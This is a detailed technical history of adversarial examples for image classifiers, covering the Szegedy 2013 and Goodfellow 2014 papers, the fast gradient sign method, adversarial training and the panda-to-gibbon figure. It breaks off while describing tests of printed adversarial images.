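# The panda-to-gibbon adversarial example: its origin in the work of Szegedy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2011 to 2015

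## The discovery of adversarial examples, 2011 to 2014

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known one, a neural network labels a photograph of a panda "panda", but after a change too faint for a person to see, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with much greater confidence. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published that picture in December 2014. Szegedy and six co-authors had described the effect a year earlier, and Szegedy dates its discovery to 2011. Researchers working on spam filters had been fooling simpler classifiers since 2004.

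### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, represented as a row of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, giving 784 numbers, which experimenters usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A last step, the softmax, turns the results into one probability per class. MNIST has ten classes, and the version of ImageNet (a large dataset of labelled photographs) relevant here has a thousand. The class with the highest probability is the network's output, and that probability is its confidence.

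Training reduces a cost function, or loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is for a given image and label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The training program uses calculus to find how the cost changes with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, repeating this many thousands of times.

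The same calculation works on pixels. Hold the weights fixed, ask how the cost changes as each pixel value changes, and the resulting list of rates is the input gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote out a close relative of it for a network with one hidden layer, using the network's output g in place of the cost:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

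Here xᵢ is the i-th input, vₖᵢ the weight from that input to hidden unit k, δₖ the output of that unit, and wₖ the weight from that unit to the final output. Deeper networks need longer chains of these products, but the principle is the same.

Anyone with the input gradient can tell which pixels to change, and in which direction, to do the most damage to a network's classification. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) refuted the common expectation that a tiny change could do very little. It also set out the reasoning behind that expectation. The reasoning was that a good network recognises the same object from viewpoints whose pixels have little in common, so it should also correctly classify images that differ only slightly from a training image. Every picture within some small distance of a correctly labelled dog should still receive a high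 probability of "dog", because an imperceptible change does not turn a dog into anything else.

### Evasion before deep learning

Designers of spam filters could not reason like this, because their opponents chose the inputs. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the problem as a game. Its filter used naive Bayes, which adds up a fixed amount of evidence for or against spam from each feature of a message and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer can change features, each at some cost, and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. Finding that set exactly is computationally hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues gave an approximate method that is fast enough. Szegedy's group posed nearly the same problem nine years later, with pixels in place of words and distance in place of cost.

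By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs, were easy to fool, and the idea had spread that nonlinear ones would resist attack better. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, describes a 2013 study of malicious PDF files by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. Their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, worked for only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the classifier's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and a better one was available.

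That better attack, by Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used the gradient to move an input step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for the true class, within a limit on the total change. On MNIST, they altered a "3" until a linear support vector machine classified it as a "7", although it only weakly resembled one. When they added a "mimicry" term, which pulled the image towards known examples of the target class, the result looked like a blend of the two digits. Against PDF malware detectors, the attacker could only add keywords to a file, but adding five to ten was enough to get almost any malicious file past the linear classifier.

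Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but this was because the attack's search was weak. As the formula above shows, when the output g is very close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) is close to zero, so the gradient gives the attacker almost no direction to follow. The mimicry term supplied a direction, and the networks then failed too.

### From the drawer to the 2013 paper

In an undated interview with Alexandr Wang, published by Scale AI, Szegedy says that he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and left them "lying in my drawer" for more than a year. He and his manager planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he says he was too lazy to write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Several prospective contributors dropped out or held back their material, and most of what remained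 was about adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper, has told the story in lectures. One of his slides for a Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), is titled "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". Aman Chadha's notes on a Stanford lecture, *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), give a fuller account. Szegedy wanted to understand how a well-performing network worked, so he took a picture of one object and used the gradient to push it towards another class. The network's label switched, but the picture hardly changed, although one would expect it to start looking like the second object. The change was so small that a viewer would suspect a bug.

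The lecture notes date the discovery to 2013, two years later than Szegedy does. Szegedy's account is first-hand, and the paper dates from 2013, so the lecture probably gave the date of publication instead. But some of the work in the paper must be later than 2011, because its most famous pictures use AlexNet, a network for ImageNet photographs that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues did not describe until 2012.

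Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper on 21 December 2013 and last revised it in February 2014. It was runner-up for a Test of Time award in 2024, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners* (2024). The plural in its title comes from Zaremba's plan, as does its first half, which concerns the meaning of single units. Earlier researchers had collected the images that most strongly activate one unit in a network's upper layers and found a theme in them, such as white flowers. The paper shows that images chosen using a random combination of units look just as coherent, and concludes that meaning lies in the whole space of activations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, was unimpressed by both the earlier claim and the paper's critique of it. His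 *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) points out that people are very good at finding themes in random collections.

Biggio and Roli complain that much of the later literature wrongly dates the start of the field to 2014, and the record supports them. They describe their own gradient attack and Szegedy's as parallel discoveries, one from work on security and the other from work on interpreting networks. They also claim to have run the first experiment on transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. In the PDF study, an attacker who could not inspect the detector trained a substitute on just 100 files labelled by the detector, and attacks on the substitute worked almost as well on the original. Szegedy's group added larger networks, changes too small to see, transfer between networks of different design, and the name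 "adversarial example".

### The search for the smallest perturbation

The perturbation is the change added to an image, pixel by pixel; the 2013 paper writes it r. Given an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and some wrong label l, the task is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation. The first condition demands the wrong label. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still a picture.

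As it stands, the first condition is awkward, since f jumps from one label to the next and offers no slope to follow. The paper therefore trades it for a penalty and minimises

c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is measured against the wrong label, so lowering it makes the network more confident in that label, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a school bus. The loss varies smoothly with the pixels, so the input gradient shows how to change them to reduce it. The group minimized the loss using a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their allowed range. L-BFGS is a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent.

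The weight c controls how strongly distortion is penalized. If c is too high, r stays close to zero and the label does not change; if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. An outer search tries different values of c to find the point where the wrong label just appears. (The paper refers to the minimum c that works, but since c multiplies the size of r, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that works.) For a convex loss, which has a single valley, this procedure would give the exact answer. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the perturbations in the paper give only an upper limit on the minimum size, and smaller ones may well exist.

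### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every network and every image they tried, and each was hard to tell from the original image. Each row of their AlexNet pictures shows a photograph that the network classified correctly, the perturbation magnified ten times, and the altered photograph. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The group chose the pictures at random and discarded none. Over 64 examples the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The attack also worked on a car classifier built on top of a network with about a billion parameters that had been trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

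On MNIST, the direction of a distortion mattered much more than its size, which the paper measures as the root mean square change per pixel. An average adversarial distortion of about 0.06 was enough to reduce a small network's accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently at random, with a standard deviation of 1, although this noise was some sixteen times as large and left the digits hardly readable.

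One of the MNIST models had no hidden layers, only weights and a softmax. It failed at an average distortion of 0.062, close to the 0.058 and 0.065 of two networks with hidden layers, so the vulnerability did not require hidden layers. Heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the necessary distortion to 0.14, but that model also got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong.

In the transfer experiments, the group tested whether each network merely had its own accidental flaws. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. The first and second used the same half but differed in size. The third had the same design as the first but used the other half. The group then made adversarial examples for the first network from test images and fed them to all three. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

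| Change to the test images | First network | Different size, same half | Same size, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for the first network (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At its original size, the perturbation transferred only weakly to the network trained on separate data, which misclassified 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.1% of the unaltered ones. The 43% error after enlargement is much stronger evidence of transfer, because noise of the same size had almost no effect. It shows that the two networks shared many weaknesses even though they had no training images in common.

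### The first attempt at adversarial training

A network can also be trained on adversarial examples, as Biggio and colleagues had suggested in their conclusion. Szegedy's group tried this on a small MNIST network. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training.

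Training on altered images alone did not improve the network. The group also had to perturb the outputs of the inner layers and train the layers above on those, a detail the paper calls "subtle, but essential". The improvement was measured on ordinary digits, and the paper does not report whether the trained network resisted a new attack. Shalizi noted that the procedure might just be moving the adversarial examples somewhere else.

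### Explanations on offer before December 2014

Two findings were evidence against the obvious explanation, overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training data. Adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different data, which should have contained different accidents, and the networks had low error on new images. The low error also made adversarial examples more puzzling, because it was unclear how a network could classify nearly every test image correctly when nearly every one had an almost identical counterpart that it misclassified.

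Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Every interval contains rational numbers, however short it is, yet a number drawn at random from it is almost never rational. Similarly, adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet still lie close to every picture in it. This resolves the contradiction but doesn't explain why a network should have such a set of errors, and they admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur. The comparison also can't be exact. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the pixels, so if "ostrich" is clearly the most probable label at one point, it is also the most probable in a small region around that point. Such a region has volume, while the set of rational numbers has none. The enlarged perturbations in the table are also hard to reconcile with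 the idea. They moved the images well beyond the point where misclassification began, and the first network still got every one of them wrong, which would be surprising if adversarial examples occupied only tiny isolated pockets.

The paper's other proposal was to measure how far each layer can stretch a small difference between two inputs. For layer k the bound is the smallest number Lₖ such that

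‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for all x and r

where φₖ is the operation that the layer performs. In a layer that multiplies by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero, Lₖ is at most the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector. For AlexNet's eight layers with weights the group computed limits between 2.75 and 11. Stretching compounds from layer to layer, and the product of the eight is roughly 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. On paper, an invisible change at the input could become an enormous one at the output.

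These are only upper limits, however. A difference would grow by the full product only if each layer in turn stretched it as much as that layer can. Szegedy and colleagues stress that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not show that any do. The bounds also do not explain transfer. Shalizi found the argument unpersuasive for another reason: the bound is global, covering the worst case anywhere in the space of possible inputs, while the puzzle is about what happens right beside ordinary photographs.

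Shalizi himself suggested that the networks were doing exactly what they had been trained to do. Training rewards correct answers on a finite set of images, and even ten million images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions. Nothing in the procedure constrains what the function does in those gaps. In the notes, he also asked for someone to try the same attack on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had done so the year before, which supports the complaint that researchers in the two fields did not read each other's work.

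Another member of the reading group, David Choi, wondered whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so unless the margin between classes is very wide, most points will be close to some boundary. This explanation would apply to any network with a large number of inputs. A month later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), also started from the number of dimensions, but they attributed the effect to networks responding almost linearly to their inputs.

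## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method, December 2014

According to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016), Szegedy's group had tentatively attributed the isolated pockets of error to the high nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They worked out the most damaging small change to the input of a purely linear model, then applied the same formula to deep networks.

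### Small changes that add up

For weights w and an input x, both lists of n numbers, a linear classifier's score is the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and a score above zero means one class, below zero the other. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so an attacker who wants to raise the score needs a large w·η from an η that nobody will notice.

The 2013 search had measured perturbations by Euclidean length. Goodfellow and colleagues used the max norm, written ‖η‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and capped it at a small number ε (epsilon). They chose it because images have limited precision. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every change is too small for the file to record, there is no good reason for a classifier to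 give the two pictures different labels. They called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) traces the use of the max norm for adversarial examples to this concern about precision.

Under the max norm, the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately. The product wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore

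η = ε sign(w)

where sign replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Pixel i adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so if the average size of a weight is m, the whole perturbation adds εmn. (The paper's text has η = sign(w) here, but the result εmn requires the missing ε.)

CS231n's *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a set of notes on a 2016 Stanford lecture by Andrej Karpathy, works through a case with ten inputs:

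w = (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)
x = (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1)

The score is −3. Logistic regression turns a score z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.05 for class 1 and so 95% confidence in class 0. Now let ε be 0.5 and move every input by that amount in the direction of its weight's sign:

x + η = (1.5, −1.5, 3.5, −2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5, −3.5, 4.5, 1.5)

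Each of the ten changes adds 0.5 to the score, raising it from −3 to 2. The probability of class 1 is now 0.88.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each pixel in each of three colours. With weights of size 1 and an ε of only 0.007, the value used for the panda picture, the aligned perturbation raises the score by about 1,054. If the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, each input would contribute 0.007 or −0.007 to the score, and these contributions would mostly cancel. The variances of independent terms add, so the typical size of the sum is εm√n, or about 2.7. The aligned change therefore has √n times the effect of the random one, which is about 3 times for ten inputs, 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for the colour image. This fits the 2013 finding that the network could still recognise digits under noise far larger than the perturbations that fooled it.

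However, weights of size 1 are unrealistic for so many inputs. A layer's weights typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n as its number of inputs, n, grows. The aligned change then grows only with √n, to about 2.7 for the photograph, while the random change stays at 0.007. The ratio between them is the same as before, but the score rises much less than it would with weights of size 1.

For linear models, the explanation follows from arithmetic, and it accounts for the failure of the 2013 model with no hidden layers. It also applies to photographs. According to CS231n, mixing a little of a linear classifier's "goldfish" weights into a picture made the classifier label it a goldfish with 100% confidence.

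### One step along the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting its inputs to its output. But any smooth function looks nearly linear close up, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the cost function with its linear approximation around the image:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Here J is the cost, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓJ the input gradient. Only the last term depends on the perturbation, and it is a dot product like w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning gives

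η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, to find the gradient for every input pixel in one backward pass through the network. The attacker then moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, ignoring the gradient's size.

The 2013 search needed many such passes for each image, and it looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The fast method instead fixes the size of the change, ε, and raises the loss for the correct label as much as possible under the linear approximation, without targeting a particular wrong label. Many images would change label at a lower ε.

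A single step works only if the linear approximation holds over the whole distance ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to, because designers make networks nearly linear on purpose. A rectified linear unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit, the type in most of their experiments, outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Both are linear except at the points where they switch from one piece to another. Sigmoid units flatten out at high and low inputs, where training stalls, so practitioners tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle of their range.

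The group tested this on one image of a "4", moving it back and forth along the direction given by the fast method and recording the ten numbers that a maxout network fed into its softmax. Plotted against ε, these numbers formed clearly straight segments, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the website KDnuggets, Goodfellow describes the same pattern for a picture of a car. These plots are clearer evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets than anything in the 2013 paper, although each follows a single image.

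### Results on digits and small photographs

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Data | ε | Altered images misclassified | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
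| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression got only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s wrong. The method is exact for this model, meaning that no other perturbation within the same limit does more damage. The perturbation uses the same pattern for every image, added to digits of one class and subtracted from digits of the other. A person can see no connection between this pattern and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

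An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these changes are easy to see, and the argument from 8-bit precision cannot justify them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that MNIST pixels essentially mean "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes smaller than half the range, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The 2013 search had fooled similar models with roughly a quarter of the distortion, so the fast method, though it took little computation, used much larger perturbations than necessary.

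The authors treated the success of such a crude method as evidence for the linear explanation. Its success shows that the gradient at the original image still predicts fairly well how the cost changes some distance away, which would be unlikely if the cost were extremely irregular. It is weaker evidence that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, since a moderately curved function could also misclassify an image after a step of 0.25.

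The linear account also predicts overconfidence far from the training data, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away. The group fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network was wrong on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax model without hidden layers was wrong on 59.8%. Part of the effect came from the softmax, which makes the ten probabilities add up to one. When the group gave each class its own independent output, the maxout network's error fell to 68%.

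### Adversarial training with the fast method

Szegedy's group had been unable to experiment much with adversarial training because each example took so long to make. The fast method removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image, and the second is the loss on its adversarial version, with the correct label unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally, and did not look for a better value. The training program makes new adversarial examples against the network's current weights at every step, so the network cannot memorise a fixed set.

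They first aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Adversarial training lowered the error of a maxout network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits in a test set of 10,000. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial examples to decide when to stop training. Four of five runs reached 0.77% and the other 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%, so most of the improvement came from the adversarial examples rather than the added units. The average was the best reported for networks that receive no information about which pixels are neighbours, but the authors acknowledged that it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%.

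Resistance to adversarial examples improved much more. The error rate on those with an ε of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The network had learned to resist the fast gradient sign method, but these results do not establish that it could resist other attacks, and the paper does not report trying the stronger 2013 search on it. The adversarially trained network also misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made for the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% of those made for the trained network itself. An attack should work better when it uses the target network's own gradient, so the one-step method was probably missing some of the trained network's weak points.

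Training on random noise was the obvious alternative that needed less computation, and the group ran two controls to test it. One randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel during training, and the other added a random amount between −ε and ε. The resulting networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, close to the 89.4% for a network with no such training. As in the worked example, the effects of noise on different pixels tend to cancel. Its dot product with any fixed direction averages zero, so it usually leaves the cost almost unchanged and often lowers it. Since the random ±ε changes were as large as the adversarial ones, the comparison is strong evidence that the resistance from adversarial training came from the direction of the perturbations.

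Another control tested L¹ weight decay, whose penalty is proportional to ‖w‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights. For logistic regression, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the two methods look alike on paper. The worst perturbation lowers the score for the correct class by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

where b is a constant and ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). (The paper puts y in front of the whole bracket, which gives the first term the wrong sign when y = −1.) The function ζ is nearly zero for strongly negative values. Once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide enough margin, the term ε‖w‖₁ hardly matters, whereas weight decay penalises large weights no matter how well the model performs. In practice, adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with an ε of 0.25, but a weight decay coefficient a hundred times smaller, applied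 to the first layer, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

Goodfellow and colleagues also disagreed with the 2013 paper about where to apply the perturbation. Szegedy's group had considered it essential to perturb the inner layers of their sigmoid network. In the new experiments, units with no upper limit on their output developed very large activations, which made a perturbation of fixed size negligible, and it was usually better to perturb only the image.

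### Why different networks make the same mistakes

The linear account offers a reason why different networks often share adversarial examples, which should be rare if the examples were scattered as finely as the rational numbers. A perturbation raises the cost if its dot product with the network's gradient is positive, and it causes an error if ε is also large enough. Many directions meet the first condition, so a perturbation made for one network needs only a rough alignment with another network's gradient to cause an error in that network too. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this alignment is common because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, even from different samples of the data. That would also explain why the 2013 perturbations transferred so much better once enlarged.

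Goodfellow and his co-authors also tried to explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They hypothesized that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is far from linear because its response is high only near a stored central point and fades with distance.

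On images that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax model gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Most of that gap came from the two models' different error rates. When the group counted only images that both the maxout network and the model being compared with it got wrong, the softmax model's label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network's label matched it 54.3% of the time.

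The hypothesis predicts the higher agreement between maxout and softmax. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement with maxout is also high for a nonlinear model, given nine possible wrong labels. The authors noted that the RBF network agreed with softmax at almost the same rate, 53.6%, and concluded that its behaviour also had a strong linear component. Another possible explanation is that some digits resemble each other, so any reasonable classifier confuses the same pairs. The experiment did not control for this, for example by measuring how often the models agree on their mistakes with ordinary digits. The figures therefore support a link between linearity and shared errors but do not show how much of transfer it explains. The authors claimed only that linear behaviour was a major cause of the shared mistakes, and said it did not account for all of them.

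### Ensembles, generative models and RBF networks

One rival explanation was that adversarial examples result from quirks of individual networks, which should cancel out when several networks are averaged. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by averaging twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the perturbations were aimed at the whole ensemble, with an ε of 0.25, and 87.9% when they were aimed at just one member. This is good evidence against the explanation, at least for networks with the same design and training data.

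Another hypothesis was that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate classes, not what real images look like. The group tested this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns the distribution of the images themselves. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. The result shows that generative training is not enough by itself, although the authors said that other forms of it might still work.

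The RBF network came closest to resisting adversarial examples. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits, and it assigned none of the noise images to a digit. It was weak at classifying new images, because an RBF unit doesn't respond when an object differs significantly from the stored example. The group tried to build deep networks from RBF and other quadratic units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the perturbations had a high error even on its training data.

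From this they concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool. The evidence for a general trade-off is thin, because it consists largely of failed attempts with one training method, stochastic gradient descent. They themselves suggested that better optimisation methods might avoid this trade-off. They also pointed out that a network with at least one hidden layer and enough units can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image, which a linear model cannot do. Goodfellow added that people classify these images correctly, which is a simpler reason to think that a solution exists.

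## The panda figure and how it became famous

The changes to the digits in the MNIST experiments are visible. To demonstrate the fast method with a change too small to see, Goodfellow and colleagues used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, the network used in the winning entry in the 2014 ImageNet classification contest.

Szegedy was also the first author of *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers, most of them grouped into modules that apply filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel. It has a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. All its convolutions use rectified linear units, one of the nearly linear designs that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. The winning entry combined seven such networks and 144 crops of each photograph, and its five most probable labels did not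 include the correct one in 6.67% of cases. A single network with a single crop had an error of 10.07% by the same measure.

### The three panels

The figure shows a sum. GoogLeNet labels the photograph on the left "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The figure adds 0.007 times a square of coloured static, which GoogLeNet labels "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. The result, on the right, looks the same as the original photograph, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The loss for the label "panda" rose from 0.55 to at least about 5, because "panda" could have at most the remaining 0.7% confidence.

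The static in the middle panel is the sign of the input gradient. The figure shows it before the group multiplied it by 0.007, so it appears about 143 times as strong as the change they added to the photograph. At its true strength, the panel would look like a plain grey square.

The label "nematode" does not affect the result. GoogLeNet divides its probability among 1,000 classes, so some class has the highest probability whatever the input. At 8.2%, this label would not have counted as an error in the group's MNIST noise tests, which required more than 50%. The figure's layout can still lead readers to add up the labels. In a 2020 summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the figure an "amusing example" and jokes about whether a panda plus a nematode makes a gibbon.

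No one chose "gibbon", because the fast method has no target. The probability goes to whichever other class gains most from the change. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, this is often a class close to the correct one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, complain that such methods can produce uninteresting mistakes on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Labelling a panda "gibbon" is a milder error than labelling a school bus "ostrich", a class that Szegedy's group had picked in advance.

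The fast method used to make the panda example does not aim for a particular class, but popular accounts often describe it as if it did. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the perturbation as "calculated to make the image be recognized as a gibbon". TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an explainer for data professionals, says the image was pushed towards a target class with the smallest change possible, which describes the 2013 search much better than the fast method. *Attacking Neural Networks*, a set of university course slides from 2019, correctly lists the method as "Not targeted" and adds that it is often not very successful.

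The figure shows that a single step of this size can change a network's classification, but it covers only one photograph and one network, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Goodfellow and colleagues give no error rate for ImageNet and do not explain how they chose the panda, whereas Szegedy's group had picked its ostrich photographs at random. The network's original confidence in "panda" was also only 57.7%, so this photograph may have been easier to make the network misclassify than most.

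### What an epsilon of 0.007 means

According to the caption, an ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one level on the scale from 0 to 255, after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers. Neither paper gives the scale of that conversion. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* mentions only that the network subtracts the mean, which shifts the values without rescaling them.

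The pixel scale can be partly reconstructed from the value 0.007. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, one level would be 1/255, or 0.0039, and 0.007 would be nearly two levels. If they ran from −1 to 1, one level would be 2/255, or 0.0078, which becomes 0.007 when cut to three decimals. The TensorFlow tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* (fast gradient sign method), written for Google's machine-learning library, uses this wider range for a later network, MobileNetV2. The range is therefore plausible for GoogLeNet, but still a guess. On that scale, a change of exactly 0.007 is 0.89 of a level.

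Goodfellow made the stronger claim in the 2015 KDnuggets post that the group's change to the network's 32-bit input was too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues likewise write in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that an ordinary 8-bit PNG file cannot store the perturbation, because it is smaller than 1/255 of the range. If so, the two pandas in the published figure are identical pixel for pixel, and GoogLeNet would also classify a copy of the right-hand image as "panda".

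However, this depends on rounding. If a colour value of 120 changes by 0.89 of a level, it becomes 120.89 or 119.11. A program that rounds to the nearest level stores 121 or 119, which keeps the whole pattern and slightly strengthens it. A program that drops the fraction stores 120 or 119, so only the downward changes survive. Rounding to the nearest level erases the pattern completely only if the change is less than half a level. If the caption is exact, the change is one full level, which an 8-bit file can store. Goodfellow's statement is first-hand and may correctly describe the published file, but it does not follow from the number 0.007.

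Adversarial examples can exist in ordinary image files, although the panda example might depend on numbers that no real image file contains. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This changes each colour value by at most one level, and an ordinary file can store the result.

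### Printed and photographed images

Printing a picture and photographing the page alters its pixels far more than rounding does. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples survive this process, and did nothing to help the perturbations survive it. They made the examples for Inception v3 and printed them beside the unaltered originals on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. They then photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, pointing it roughly straight at the page under ordinary indoor lighting. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and cut out each picture.

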